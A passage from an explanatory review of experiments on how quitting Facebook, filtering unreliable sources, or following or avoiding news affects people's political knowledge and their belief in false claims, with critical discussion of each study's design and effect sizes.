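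In a survey on 19 April, between the two rounds, people who had received advice scored 0.08 SD higher on political news than those who had only deactivated, and also higher than the control group. That gain came from recognising true news rather than spotting false headlines. Ten days later it had gone, and they too seemed to know less than the control group. The advice had not led them to follow more news, since they reported spending less time on it than the control group in both surveys. There is no obvious way for the advice to have worked, and Arceneaux and colleagues admit that the brief gain may have been luck.

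A few messages are a weak form of help, so their failure leaves open whether people can learn to replace Facebook with something better. But it suggests that telling people to look for good sources is not enough. They may need a specific replacement, such as a newspaper subscription or a fixed time for the evening news.

The estimate of 0.07 SD probably understates the effect of leaving completely, because it measures the effect of being asked to quit, and many people did not fully comply. Ipsos checked the accounts and sent reminders but did not record how many people needed one. In the April survey, only 38 percent of those who had deactivated without advice said they had not looked at Facebook at all, though more than 70 percent said they looked at most once a day. If the whole effect came from that 38 percent, it would average about 0.18 SD among them (0.07 ÷ 0.38). The others had cut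 down too, so the effect of leaving completely is likely to be between 0.07 and 0.18 SD. Participants were also free to return during the four days before the final survey, which asked about the past week's news, so some could have caught up.

Arceneaux and colleagues then combined their result with those of earlier trials, including a smaller one in Bosnia-Herzegovina, and estimated that political knowledge fell by an average of 0.09 standard deviations. Several teams found a loss in different countries, which is much more convincing than any single estimate.

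The researchers think the loss arises because Facebook shows news to people who do not look for it. When cable television and the internet offered more entertainment, people with little interest in politics could avoid the news more easily. Social media exposed them to some of it again, because their friends post about events such as elections. If this is right, people who already read a newspaper every day should lose little by leaving, but the researchers did not test that directly. They expected larger losses among graduates and older people, who tend to follow more news, but found no reliable difference by education or age.

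*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that several studies designed to identify causes linked digital media to greater political knowledge. But it also cites evidence that political knowledge falls among people who come to assume the news will find them and stop looking for it. People who leave Facebook lose the news it supplied before they have rebuilt the habit of looking for news themselves, so they may be least informed in the first few weeks.

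### Who took part, and for how long

Few of the people invited to these experiments joined them. The 2018 study had about 1.5 participants for every thousand people who saw its adverts, and the rate for the 2020 Facebook study was nearly the same. The Instagram study had six for every thousand invitations. Most of this selection happened when people decided whether to respond to the invitation.

Those who joined in 2020 were more liberal than other users and engaged more with posts about civic life. The researchers' weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as how many rumours a person's friends share. Some of the people who rely most on Facebook for news, true or false, may be among those who would not leave it for $150.

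An average can also hide large differences between participants. If 5 percent of them accounted for the whole gain in fact knowledge, each would have gained 0.84 SD, which is more than the gap between graduates and non-graduates, and the other 95 percent would have lost news knowledge without gaining any fact knowledge. Changes in overall knowledge did not differ significantly between heavy and light Facebook users, but time on Facebook is a poor measure of how much false content a person sees. An experiment that recruited people whose feeds contain the most false content might find that quitting helps them considerably.

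People who drop out of a trial can also bias its results, though this seems to be a minor problem in the 2020 study. About 91 percent of those who quit Facebook and 89 percent of the control group completed the final survey, and those who remained in each group had similar characteristics. Self-reporting isn't much of a problem for the main result either, because a quiz tests knowledge directly. It is a greater weakness in the figures on television and radio, and in the French figures on who stayed off Facebook.

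A more serious limit is that the break was short. The 2020 study compares people whose Facebook use differed by five weeks, many of whom had used it for years. Someone who picked up a false belief in 2017 would not lose it just by staying away for a few weeks in 2020. The quizzes mostly covered stories from the weeks of the break, so they show how quitting affects the new beliefs people pick up, not whether it removes old ones.

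Over several years the effects might add up, as people missed a few more events and avoided a few more rumours each month. Or the effects might fade as people noticed that they were missing things and found other sources. Arceneaux and colleagues point out that participants who planned to return had little reason to form new habits. People who leave for good have more reason to, and they leave by choice, not for money. Their results could be better than those of the people in these experiments, but the experiments were too short to test this.

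All three experiments took place just before national elections, when political news and rumours are unusually common, so people who quit had more of both to miss than they would in a quiet month. Other media also cover politics heavily during elections, so someone who left Facebook in October 2020 could still hear about the campaign almost anywhere. In quieter times, they might have fewer other ways to hear about a story.

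*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that Facebook made news less visible over those years, so people who leave now may lose less news than participants did in 2020. That does not make leaving better for accuracy overall, because it also matters whether false content became rarer. A feed with less news also has fewer reports that could contradict a rumour.

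### One person quitting and everyone quitting

Deactivation experiments cannot show what would happen if everyone quit at once. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains why one person leaving can have different effects from a whole community leaving. The paper is about teenagers' mental health, but the distinction also applies to beliefs.

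Felton defines two effects. Let Y stand for the outcome of interest, such as a person's score on a news quiz:

- local effect = average of [ Y if only this person quits − Y if nobody quits ]
- global effect = average of [ Y if everybody quits − Y if nobody quits ]

Quitting alone has the same effect on a person as everyone quitting only if other people's use of social media doesn't affect that person. Felton compares quitting alone to giving up cigarettes in a badly ventilated block of flats. The resident who gives up still breathes the neighbours' smoke, so the resident's health improves less than it would if the whole building gave up.

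People who quit social media can still be exposed to it second-hand. A friend may show them a post or repeat a rumour from Facebook, and the newspapers they read may choose stories that spread well online. Quitting would therefore protect a person from false beliefs less than it would if everyone else quit too.

But friends also pass on true news. Suppose Ruth hears of 80 out of 100 important events while she uses Facebook, and believes 20 false stories. If only she quits, her friends still tell her much of what they read there, so she hears of 76 events and believes 17 false stories. If her friends quit too and none of them finds another source, she might hear of only 65 events and believe 8 false stories. She would then miss more true news than if she had quit alone, but also believe fewer false stories. If her friends turn to newspapers instead, she might hear of 85 events, more than when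 she used Facebook. Felton thinks it plausible that the global effect on mental health is larger than the local one. For belief accuracy, even the direction of the global effect is unclear.

Felton also distinguishes leaving social media from never having joined. Someone who quits Facebook after ten years may keep the habits and beliefs they formed there, so the deactivation experiments provide little evidence about whether a teenager who stays off social media will grow up with more accurate beliefs.

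These criticisms matter most for laws and for claims about what Facebook has done to society. Someone deciding whether to close their own account will nearly always be quitting alone, and Felton accepts that ordinary trials are useful for that decision. For that person, the trials' more important limits are that the breaks were short and participants were paid.

Researchers can study what happens when more people quit at once by assigning whole groups to do so. Yaputra (2026), in *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health*, reports on such a trial with 1,502 people in 30 Indonesian provincial capitals. Princeton University and the polling organisation SMRC asked some participants to stop using social media for a month on their own, and others to stop along with everyone in their household. A third group carried on as usual. The trial measured mental health and sleep but not knowledge,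 so it does not show whether quitting together changes what people believe. Such trials are also hard to run. Only about a third of the other household members complied, according to Felton.

### A trial in 23 countries

A much broader experiment is under way. In *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan to ask people in 23 countries to cut their social media use for two weeks, with more than 8,000 participants in total. The four main outcomes are news knowledge, well-being, attitudes towards other groups and how much online hostility people encounter.

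The researchers will also compare countries by income, inequality and strength of democracy. These differences could affect accuracy because the alternatives to social media vary by country. In a country with a free press, someone who spends less time on Facebook can read independent reporting elsewhere. Where the government controls newspapers and television, social media may be one of the few places to find such reporting, so someone who cuts back could lose much more of their access to it.

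The trial should help show how far the loss of news knowledge extends beyond the United States and Europe. It is less suited to testing whether people who cut back believe fewer rumours, since belief in misinformation is not among its main outcomes. Its effects may also be smaller simply because it lasts two weeks, less than the American and French breaks, and participants will reduce their use instead of stopping.

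*Nature* accepted the plan in principle before the main data existed, so reviewers could not favour it for a striking result. Rathje and colleagues have run pilots with 894 people in three countries, but they are withholding the results because they want academics and the public to predict the outcome of the full experiment. They scheduled data collection throughout 2026, and *Nature* will review the paper again afterwards, so the findings will probably not appear before 2027.

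## Whether seeing fewer false claims changes what people believe

Filtering and quitting both rest on the assumption that people who see fewer false claims will believe fewer of them. Deactivation experiments test this poorly because someone who leaves Facebook loses true reports along with false ones. A better test removes the unreliable material and leaves the rest of the feed alone. Researchers did this on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and found no measurable change in beliefs. A smaller trial on X, formerly Twitter, reported large improvements, but its design makes this result hard to trust.

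### How much unreliable content people saw

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) used data on all active adult US users, about 231 million Facebook accounts and 200 million Instagram accounts. The study classed a source as untrustworthy if Meta had given it at least two "strikes" for posts that outside fact-checkers had rated as misinformation. A source could be a Facebook Page, a group, a website or an Instagram account.

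The trade publication AdNews (2026), in *Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing*, gives the main figures:

| Measure of exposure | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of what the median user saw | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of users who received about 80% of all exposure | 23% (53 million accounts) | 11% (22 million accounts) |
| Share of what the most exposed 2.5% of users saw | 14% or more | 10% or more |

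The median figures are well below the 5 percent that the earlier examples assumed for m, the false share of what a person sees. The true value of m could be even lower, since a source with two strikes may also publish a lot of accurate material. But it could be higher, because the count leaves out false posts from sources with fewer than two strikes.

The result is very different for the most exposed users. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney reports that untrustworthy sources supplied roughly 60 percent of the political and social content that the top 2.5 percent of Facebook users saw from Pages and groups. This group included nearly six million accounts in 2020. If half of the posts from untrustworthy sources were false, about 30 percent of that content would be false. That is just above the break-even share for a reader who gives a false belief five times the weight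 of a true one and is twice as likely to accept a true claim as to accept a false one. A user like that might well be better off without those Pages and groups.

Most of the exposure came from sources that users had chosen to follow, not from recommendations or reshared posts. A user can unfollow a Page in seconds, but the people who most need to do so are the ones who wanted to see it. In a wider review of research, *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) also found that most people see little false and inflammatory content, while a narrow fringe with strong motives for seeking it out sees most of it.

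### Three months with less of it

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of about half of nearly 16,000 users who had agreed to take part. They compared these users with the rest and found no measurable effect on any of ten outcomes, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false, and trust in the media. They also found no measurable effect among participants who had previously seen the most content from these sources, although the estimates for that group are less precise.

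The researchers put the cut in exposure at about 70 percent, but trial users' average daily views of such content fell by about 54 percent on each platform. Facebook users went from 5.6 views a day to 2.6, and Instagram users went from 22.9 to 10.6. The two percentages probably cover different parts of the platforms. Rizoiu describes the 70 percent as the fall in "the targeted feeds", whereas the daily views may include posts that people reached in other ways, such as by visiting a Page directly. On Facebook, the figures would fit together if 4.3 of the 5.6 daily views came through the targeted feeds. A 70 percent cut would leave 1.3 of those, which with the 1.3 from elsewhere makes 2.6. The 54 percent fall matters more for beliefs, because a rumour can mislead people wherever they read it.

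Either way, the change to what people saw was small. Participants on Facebook each viewed about 250 posts a day, so the researchers removed just over 1% of what they would have seen. Over three months, they removed around 270 posts per person, not all of them false or about politics.

With 8,000 people in each group, the 95 percent interval for a simple comparison extends about 0.03 SD on either side of the estimate. The intervals in this trial are probably somewhat wider, because the researchers analysed Facebook and Instagram separately. A trial of this size should still detect an effect of 0.1 SD, but it could easily miss one of 0.02 SD.

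In the 2020 deactivation experiment, people who quit Facebook gained an estimated 0.042 SD in fact knowledge. If that gain was real and came entirely from seeing less content from untrustworthy sources, removing 54 percent of that content should raise fact knowledge by about 0.023 SD, which this trial would probably not have detected. The null result is therefore compatible with a slight benefit from quitting. It is much harder to reconcile with the idea that unreliable sources on Facebook are a major cause of people's false beliefs, at least over a few months.

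Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the study's authors, says in the University of Warsaw's *content exposure on social media* that people who encounter such content already hold strong views, which may lead them to look for material that agrees with them. If so, the posts mostly repeat what their readers already think, and removing them for three months gives those readers no reason to change their minds. Participants could also hear the same claims on television or from friends.

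In a companion trial, researchers replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. This increased content from untrustworthy sources, the opposite change in exposure, but did not change what people knew, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Finding no effect from opposite changes is more convincing than finding none from one, though both results come from the same platforms and election.

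### Objections to the Meta trial

Rizoiu considers the study good science but thinks technology companies will claim too much for it. One of his objections is that the fact-checkers caught only some of the misleading content. Meta's partners published roughly 300 US fact-checks in January 2020. Software then looked for matching posts and labelled about 180 million items over the year. The trial treated anything this process missed as trustworthy and left it in people's feeds.

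Misleading posts about COVID-19 vaccines that fact-checkers missed seem to have mattered more than the ones they caught. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. EurekAlert!, a site for research news, describes the best-known example, a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. Nearly 55 million people on Facebook viewed the story. Its headline was accurate but implied that the vaccine had killed him, which no evidence supported.

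Brendan Nyhan, who also co-wrote the study, told the Pulitzer Center before the trial was published that he did not find it useful to call the *Tribune* story misinformation. He has a point, since a definition that covers accurate reporting by a major newspaper could cover almost anything. But the headline could still leave readers with a false belief, so Bernecker would count it as fake news. The trial tested the effect of seeing less from sources that fact-checkers have repeatedly caught making false claims, not the effect of seeing less misleading content of every kind. It also did not cover private messages, which researchers have studied separately on WhatsApp.

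Another objection is that the control group was using a version of Facebook with less untrustworthy content than usual. From around early November 2020, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures to slow the spread of falsehoods to all users. Bagchi and colleagues re-analysed data from a companion trial and estimated that these measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24 percent.

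The measures applied to both groups, so they do not bias the comparison, but they do make the difference between the groups smaller. If 5.6 daily views were 24 percent below normal, the normal figure would be about 7.4, and the same proportional cut would have removed four views a day instead of three. The measures covered only part of the trial, so the real difference would be smaller than that. The objection is fair, but removing one more view a day seems unlikely to turn no measurable effect into a large one.

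Critics also worry about Meta's involvement. Twelve of the 30 authors are current or former employees, and the company paid for recruitment, data collection and participants' fees. A paper from the same project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, sets out the terms. Meta and the research organisation NORC collected the data, and Meta wrote the code that processed the raw platform records, which outside researchers then reviewed. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis plan, the text and publication. Rizoiu says that they took no money from Meta, but that the project's independent evaluator still called the arrangement "independence by permission".

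These terms make it unlikely that Meta buried an unwelcome result. They offer less protection against errors in Meta's measurements, because nobody outside the company could collect the data again. The data on participants' beliefs are less of a concern because they came from surveys.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users, so the system of strikes behind the trial no longer operates there. According to AdNews, the trial's authors warn that exposure to problematic content could now increase considerably, and that their trial offers limited guidance on what would follow. Someone who leaves Facebook today may be leaving a feed with more falsehoods than the one in the trial.

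### Hiding politicians' posts on X

Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026), in *The Elite Effect*, tried a different filter during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants read X through an app the researchers had built to resemble the ordinary one. The app hid posts by politicians and other political elites from two groups, and for one of those groups it also hid posts that mentioned them. A control group saw its usual feed. Of the 1,214 people who completed the first survey, 648 completed the last one, about four weeks later.

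According to the study's *Supplementary Materials*, participants judged whether six international and six American news events had happened, and whether ten political claims were true, such as one that officials had counted 10,000 illegal votes in Arizona in 2020. They also judged five headlines with pictures, three of them false. On the events and claims, participants earned a point only if they were right and answered "definitely", so someone who correctly thought a rumour was "probably false" got no point.

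| Test | Effect of hiding elites' posts | Effect of also hiding posts about them |
|---|---|---|
| International news knowledge | +0.48 SD | +0.32 SD |
| US news knowledge | +0.28 SD | +0.24 SD |
| Susceptibility to political rumours | −0.42 SD | −0.42 SD |
| Susceptibility to false headlines with pictures | −0.66 SD | −0.68 SD |

These effects are very large for this field. The improvement on headlines with pictures is larger than the gap in news knowledge between graduates and non-graduates in the 2020 deactivation study, and about 16 times the possible gain in fact knowledge from quitting Facebook. Surprisingly, people learned more about the news after losing part of their feed, while those who left Facebook learned less.

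The most likely explanation is a flaw in how the researchers formed the groups. They recruited the control group in September and October and the other two groups in October and November. They randomly assigned the later participants to one of the two kinds of hiding, but did not randomly assign people to the control group. Most of the control group finished before the election on 5 November, while the treated groups were still using the app on that date. One of the six international questions was about the outcome of the COP29 climate conference in Baku, which opened on 11 November, so most of the control group had to answer it before the conference had begun.

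The groups also differed before the app hid anything. On headlines with pictures, the treated groups' average scores in the first survey differed from the control group's by about 0.5 points, and the estimated effect was between 0.4 and 0.5 points. On political rumours, the starting gap was 1.4 to 1.6 points and the estimated effect was about 1.2 to 1.6. Because the researchers defined each outcome as the change between the first survey and the last, the starting gaps alone could have produced effects of about this size if every group had finished with the same score.

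In one of several checks, Jaidka and colleagues compared only participants with similar characteristics. The effects on rumours and headlines remained, but the gains in knowledge became weaker and less consistent. They report how similar the matched groups were in age, gender, education and ideology, but not in their starting scores.

Other checks dealt with when people started. Among 334 people who had started within three days of someone in another group, the gain in US news knowledge disappeared and the effect on rumours grew to about 0.6 SD. When the researchers adjusted for the week each person started, the effect on rumours reached 1.3 SD. They infer that timing had hidden part of the benefit, and argue that false claims increased after the election, which should have made the test harder for the treated groups. But an estimate that triples with a change of method is not very reliable,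 and 1.3 SD is more than most people could plausibly gain from a month of filtering.

Even if some of the improvement is real, it may not come from seeing a smaller proportion of falsehoods. Left-leaning participants saw 586 posts a day in the control group, 433 when the app hid elites' posts and 350 when it also hid posts about them. The political share of the feed stayed between 6 and 7 percent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that low-credibility content fell by about six percentage points, but in the raw counts it was just under 4 percent of posts in all three groups. By that measure, participants mostly saw less of everything on X, so the treatment was closer to cutting back than to filtering.

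The results of Meta's trial and this one may also differ because the trials removed different people's posts. Meta did not let its fact-checkers rate active politicians, as the business school MIT Sloan points out, so false claims in a senator's own posts would not have earned strikes. People are also more likely to believe a claim when it comes from a politician they support. If politicians are the main source of political misperceptions, as Zaller's view of public opinion suggests, the app on X removed that source while Meta's trial left it in place.

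This theory is plausible, and someone could test it by randomly assigning people to the three groups over the same weeks. Until then, Meta's trial deserves much more weight because it had about 25 times as many participants and changed the feeds of randomly selected participants.

### A filter that removed more news than rumours

In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues published another trial from Meta's 2020 project, in which they removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Rumours often spread through these posts, which users pass on from other people.

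The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that content from untrustworthy sources, which had made up 2.6 percent of feeds on average, fell by 30.6 percent. (The median was only 1.1 percent, because a few people see much more of this content than others.) But political news fell by more than half. Participants ended up knowing less about the news, and their political attitudes did not change significantly.

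As discussed earlier, a reader who weights true and false beliefs equally needs a filter that is at least 38 times as likely to remove a false claim as a true one. The filter studied here was less likely to remove content from an untrustworthy source than to remove political news. People who argue for staying informed would predict the loss of knowledge, which resembles the loss among people who quit Facebook.

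People who filter their own feeds could make the same mistake. Muting relatives who share a lot of articles, or hiding every post about politics, will remove some rumours but may remove a larger share of the news than of the rumours. Critical ignoring avoids this only because people judge the source before deciding what to ignore.

### Whether accuracy varies with time on social media

Researchers can also follow people over time to see whether their beliefs become less accurate when they use social media more. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) did this in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* with two groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before each survey, they looked for stories that had become popular on social media and wrote short true and false statements about them, so their test depended less on which rumours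 they happened to think important.

The researchers tracked the websites and apps that 624 people in the election group and 1,010 in the pandemic group used. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and participants averaged around 0.75. Tracked use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram had no significant relationship with accuracy, whether they counted minutes, visits or hours of the day. The same was true of people who called one of these platforms their most important source of news.

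People who said they used YouTube more were very slightly more accurate in both groups, and so were those who said they used Twitter more during the pandemic. Li and colleagues suspect that errors in self-reported use explain this, since the pattern did not appear in the tracking data.

Because the analysis compares the same person at different times, lasting differences between people, such as education, cannot explain the results. But people chose how much to use social media, and their reasons may also affect what they know. For example, someone might spend more time on Twitter and read more newspapers in a week of dramatic news. The extra reading could then hide any harm Twitter does to what that person knows.

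The accuracy measure also leaves out how readily people accept claims, so someone could go from being as credulous as Ruth to being as wary as Tom without their score changing.

R. Kelly Garrett, who co-wrote the paper, had found a small effect in earlier surveys. *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019) reported that people who used social media more for political information in 2012 became slightly more likely to believe falsehoods about President Obama, especially if they were strong partisans. Garrett found no such effect for Obama's Republican opponent, and no overall effect on beliefs about the campaign issues he asked about in 2016. The effect of social media may therefore depend on which rumours are going around and whom they suit, as the deactivation results for Democrats also suggested.

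Li and colleagues measured how much time people spent on each platform, not what they saw there. They acknowledge that the few people who see most of the false content might show a different pattern. But their results make it unlikely that an ordinary user would get much better at telling true claims from false ones by spending less time on social media.

### Changing whom people follow

Since most exposure to untrustworthy sources comes from accounts that people follow, unfollowing those accounts looks like the most precise way to reduce it. Few people seem to do this on their own. *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* (Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak, 2024) found that followers of accounts that spread health misinformation rarely unfollowed them.

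In experiments on Twitter, Rathje and colleagues paid users to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers, who post mostly to attack the other side. Their main finding was that participants felt less hostile towards the other party. Reduced hostility is a reason to unfollow such accounts, but people can feel less hostile towards their opponents and still believe the same rumours about them.

Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, tried adding good sources instead of removing bad ones. For three days in February 2025, they aimed adverts at followers of five prominent X accounts that had spread health misinformation. Some adverts invited people to follow the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and others promoted Those Nerdy Girls, a team of scientists who explain health research. Half of the adverts used a plain message, and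 half urged people to break out of their information bubble.

X showed the adverts 28,582 times, sometimes more than once to the same person, and people clicked on them 296 times, or about 1 percent. The bubble message for the CDC had the highest click rate, at 1.6 percent. Those Nerdy Girls gained three followers from roughly 14,500 showings, at about $164 each. The CDC did not share its list of followers, so the number it gained is unknown.

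A click rate of 1 percent is normal for adverts on X, so the result may have more to do with advertising than with people who follow unreliable accounts. In a separate survey of 400 X users who distrusted vaccines or science, many said they disliked acting on adverts. Some distrusted the CDC, while others had never heard of Those Nerdy Girls. A recommendation from a friend might have worked better. The trial also measured clicks and follows, not beliefs, so even a successful campaign would not have shown that better sources correct people's errors.

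Evidence on whether seeing fewer false claims changes what people believe is also discouraging. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* reports a trial in which reliability labels improved the news diets of people with the worst ones but did not reduce misperceptions.

All of these trials changed what a small number of people saw while everyone else's feeds stayed the same. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that such trials miss a slower effect. When a platform ranks posts by how much reaction they are likely to get, people learn what spreads and write more of it, which changes what is available to everyone. A feed could therefore do little to persuade any one reader in three months but still fill up with worse material over several years. If Clementson is right, platforms could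 do more about false content than the trials suggest. But one person who unfollows a few accounts has almost no influence on what others write, so the small effects in the trials remain the better guide for that person.

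## Whether following the news makes beliefs more accurate

Removing unreliable posts from people's feeds did little to change what they believed. Trials that added reliable news had slightly more success. In the strongest of these, people who followed two news accounts for two weeks came to recognise a few more true stories but believed false ones about as much as before. Giving up the news for a week made no detectable difference to what people knew, although that trial could easily have missed a small loss.

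### Two news accounts for two weeks

*Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,395 Instagram or WhatsApp users in France and Germany. In March 2024, the researchers randomly assigned them to follow either two news accounts or two accounts about subjects such as cooking, film and art. Everyone had to turn on notifications and send screenshots as proof. The French news accounts were France Info, a public broadcaster, and HugoDécrypte, a popular news influencer whose coverage resembles that of mainstream outlets. The German ones belonged to two national newspapers, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

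About two weeks later, participants answered seven questions on current affairs and rated seven true and four false news stories on a scale from completely false to completely true. The researchers measured belief accuracy as the gap between a person's ratings of true and false stories. They then compared how much each group had changed since the first survey:

| Outcome | Effect of following news (SD) | 95 percent interval |
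|---|---|---|
| Current affairs knowledge | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Awareness of true stories | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Awareness of false stories | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Belief accuracy | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Trust in the news | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Feeling informed | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.05 |

The gain in knowledge was about one more correct answer for every eight people. That is slightly smaller than the loss of news knowledge among people who quit Facebook in 2020, though the quizzes were different. But the change in what people saw was also small, because posts from the two accounts appeared among everything else in participants' feeds.

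Almost all of the improvement in belief accuracy came from true stories. Participants' belief in true stories rose by 0.05 SD, while their belief in false ones did not change detectably. If following the news had simply made them more credulous, their belief in false stories should have risen too. Some participants may only have become more confident in true stories they already partly believed, but this would still make their beliefs more accurate.

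However, the trial was a poor test of whether news corrects false beliefs. The researchers wanted to include false stories that had begun circulating during the two weeks, but they could not find any in France or Germany, so they used older ones, which the news accounts had less reason to cover. The trial therefore shows that following the news does not automatically make people better at spotting falsehoods, but it did not test what happens when a newspaper debunks a rumour its readers have just heard.

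Many people may also be uninformed more often than misinformed. In 11 monthly surveys of 15,000 Americans, researchers showed participants a true political news story alongside a fake one. About 47 percent confidently picked the true story, 3 percent confidently picked the fake one, and the rest were unsure. Reading about the real event is an obvious way to help someone who is unsure.

Notifications may explain much of the gain in knowledge. Nearly 88 percent of participants proved they had followed both accounts, but only 48 percent proved they had turned on notifications for both. Knowledge rose by 0.12 SD among those who did everything they were asked. Altay and colleagues found no significant effects among those who followed the accounts without turning on notifications. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because people chose whether to comply, but the result is plausible,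 since a notification shows a headline to someone who would never have scrolled far enough to see it.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Effects of Infotainment Features in Instagram News Stories on Knowledge*, Wirz (2026) had 350 people follow a specially prepared Instagram account for a week and found that its news stories improved their knowledge of current affairs.

The French and German surveys also let researchers compare people who ordinarily consumed more news with those who consumed less. *News Informs and Boosts Discernment* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025), by the same team, reports that heavier news users learned more about current affairs between the two surveys. The researchers also tried to replicate an earlier study, in which news use made people more aware of both true and false stories but less likely to believe the false ones, and concluded that their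 results support it. This is some evidence that news can reduce false beliefs, but it is weaker than evidence from the experiment because people chose their own news habits.

### Factual adverts for people who do not use news

People who volunteer to follow a newspaper for two weeks may be unusually willing to learn from it. Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026), in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, tried to reach Americans who do not use news at all. With the non-profit Reality Team, they bought Instagram adverts and set Meta's advertising system to exclude anyone who followed or interacted with news outlets.

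The adverts were silent videos of 10 to 15 seconds about climate change, COVID-19 vaccines, election security or manipulative arguments. One gave the share of doctors who had been vaccinated. The researchers used birth months to divide people into a treatment group, which received a video, and a control group, which did not. Usually one to four days later, both groups saw an advert with one two-choice question. The researchers repeated this procedure 48 times with different videos and in different states, and collected 40,584 answers.

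In 46 of the 48 tests, people who had watched the video were more likely to give the answer it supported, and in 40 of them the difference was statistically significant. Wertz and colleagues report an average odds ratio of about 2.8. An odds ratio above 1 is larger than the ratio of the two groups' chances of being right. In one test, 63 percent of viewers and 33 percent of the control group correctly said that almost all American doctors were vaccinated, so viewers were nearly twice as likely to be right, but the odds ratio was about 3.5.

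After one set of videos, 74 percent of viewers accepted the 2020 presidential election as legitimate, compared with 21 percent of the control group. Differences this large are hard to believe, because few people would stop believing the election was stolen because of a silent advert.

Much of the gap more likely arose because the researchers questioned different kinds of people in the two groups. In the treatment group, they asked only people who had watched at least half of the video, while the control group included people who would not have watched that much. Across all the tests, about 28 percent of the accounts reached by a video watched half of it. If 21 percent of people already thought the election was legitimate and all of them watched, they would make up about three quarters of the viewers, even if the video changed nobody's mind. The real difference was surely less extreme, but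 if people who already thought the election was legitimate were even somewhat more likely to watch, the videos would look more persuasive than they were.

Meta's advertising system also showed the adverts to some kinds of people more than others. Respondents in the two groups differed in age in 91 percent of the tests and in gender in 19 percent. Wertz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make strong causal claims.

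The researchers repeated three of the climate tests up to 229 days later, and in two of them the difference between the groups had not faded. They see this as evidence that the videos had a lasting effect. But a gap that stays the same for seven months looks more like a difference that existed before anyone saw the videos, because people usually forget much of what they learn from an advert.

Even if some of the effect is real, it would not show that ordinary news helps people who avoid it. The researchers picked a fact, showed it to people and asked them about it a few days later. A news bulletin contains dozens of facts, and people will be asked about few of them. The tests are better evidence that someone who has given up the news might still absorb an occasional public health message.

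### A week without news

Deactivation experiments remove a platform, but two linked experiments changed how much news people consumed from every source. In the American experiment, researchers paid 457 people to take a week-long "news vacation" and compared them with 346 others who received no instructions. The paid group was asked to avoid news on television, radio, podcasts, websites, apps and paper, and to talk about current events as little as possible. In the Polish experiment, researchers asked 445 people to consume more news than usual for two weeks, while 494 others carried on as normal.

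Neither the Americans who gave up the news nor the Poles who followed more of it showed a detectable change in their scores on questions about current events. The researchers did not test belief in rumours, so the experiments provide no direct evidence on misperceptions.

Many participants who were asked to abstain did not, which complicates this apparent benefit of abstaining. People in both countries shared their browsing histories. The American abstainers still visited news sites 3.9 times a day, only 26 percent less than the control group's 5.2. They reported a much larger reduction, rating their news use at about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 in the control group. The browsing data did not cover phones or television, so the true reduction is uncertain. In Poland, the group assigned to follow more news visited news sites about 20 percent more often than the control group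 but did not report consuming more news overall.

The American trial was also small enough that it could easily have missed a modest loss, even one as large as the loss from quitting Facebook. With 378 abstainers and 288 others completing the final survey, the 95 percent interval for a simple comparison extends about 0.15 SD on either side of the estimate. The effect of complete abstinence is even less certain, because participants only cut back. Its interval extends about 0.2 SD on either side if they cut their news use by three quarters, as they reported, and nearly 0.6 SD if they cut it by only a quarter, as their browsing suggests.

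The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, most of which favoured no effect of changing news use. But Bayes factors can favour no effect when the true effect is small, so the Polish result does not contradict the gain Altay and colleagues found. Altay's team had about four times as many participants and could detect an effect of 0.07 SD, which the Polish experiment would probably have missed.

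The researchers think one reason for the lack of change is that most people consume little news. Only about 3 percent of the website visits in the month before the experiments were to news sites. Someone who views five online news pages a day would miss perhaps 35 in a week off, many of them about sport or the weather.

The American abstainers did come to see society as somewhat less divided. This view could be more accurate, since news coverage concentrates on conflict, but the researchers did not compare people's impressions with how divided the country was. The change was also small, and following more news in Poland did not make people see society as more divided.

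### What people know when they avoid the news by choice

The trials lasted a week or two, while some people avoid the news for years. Large surveys can include these people but cannot easily show whether avoiding the news affects what they know.

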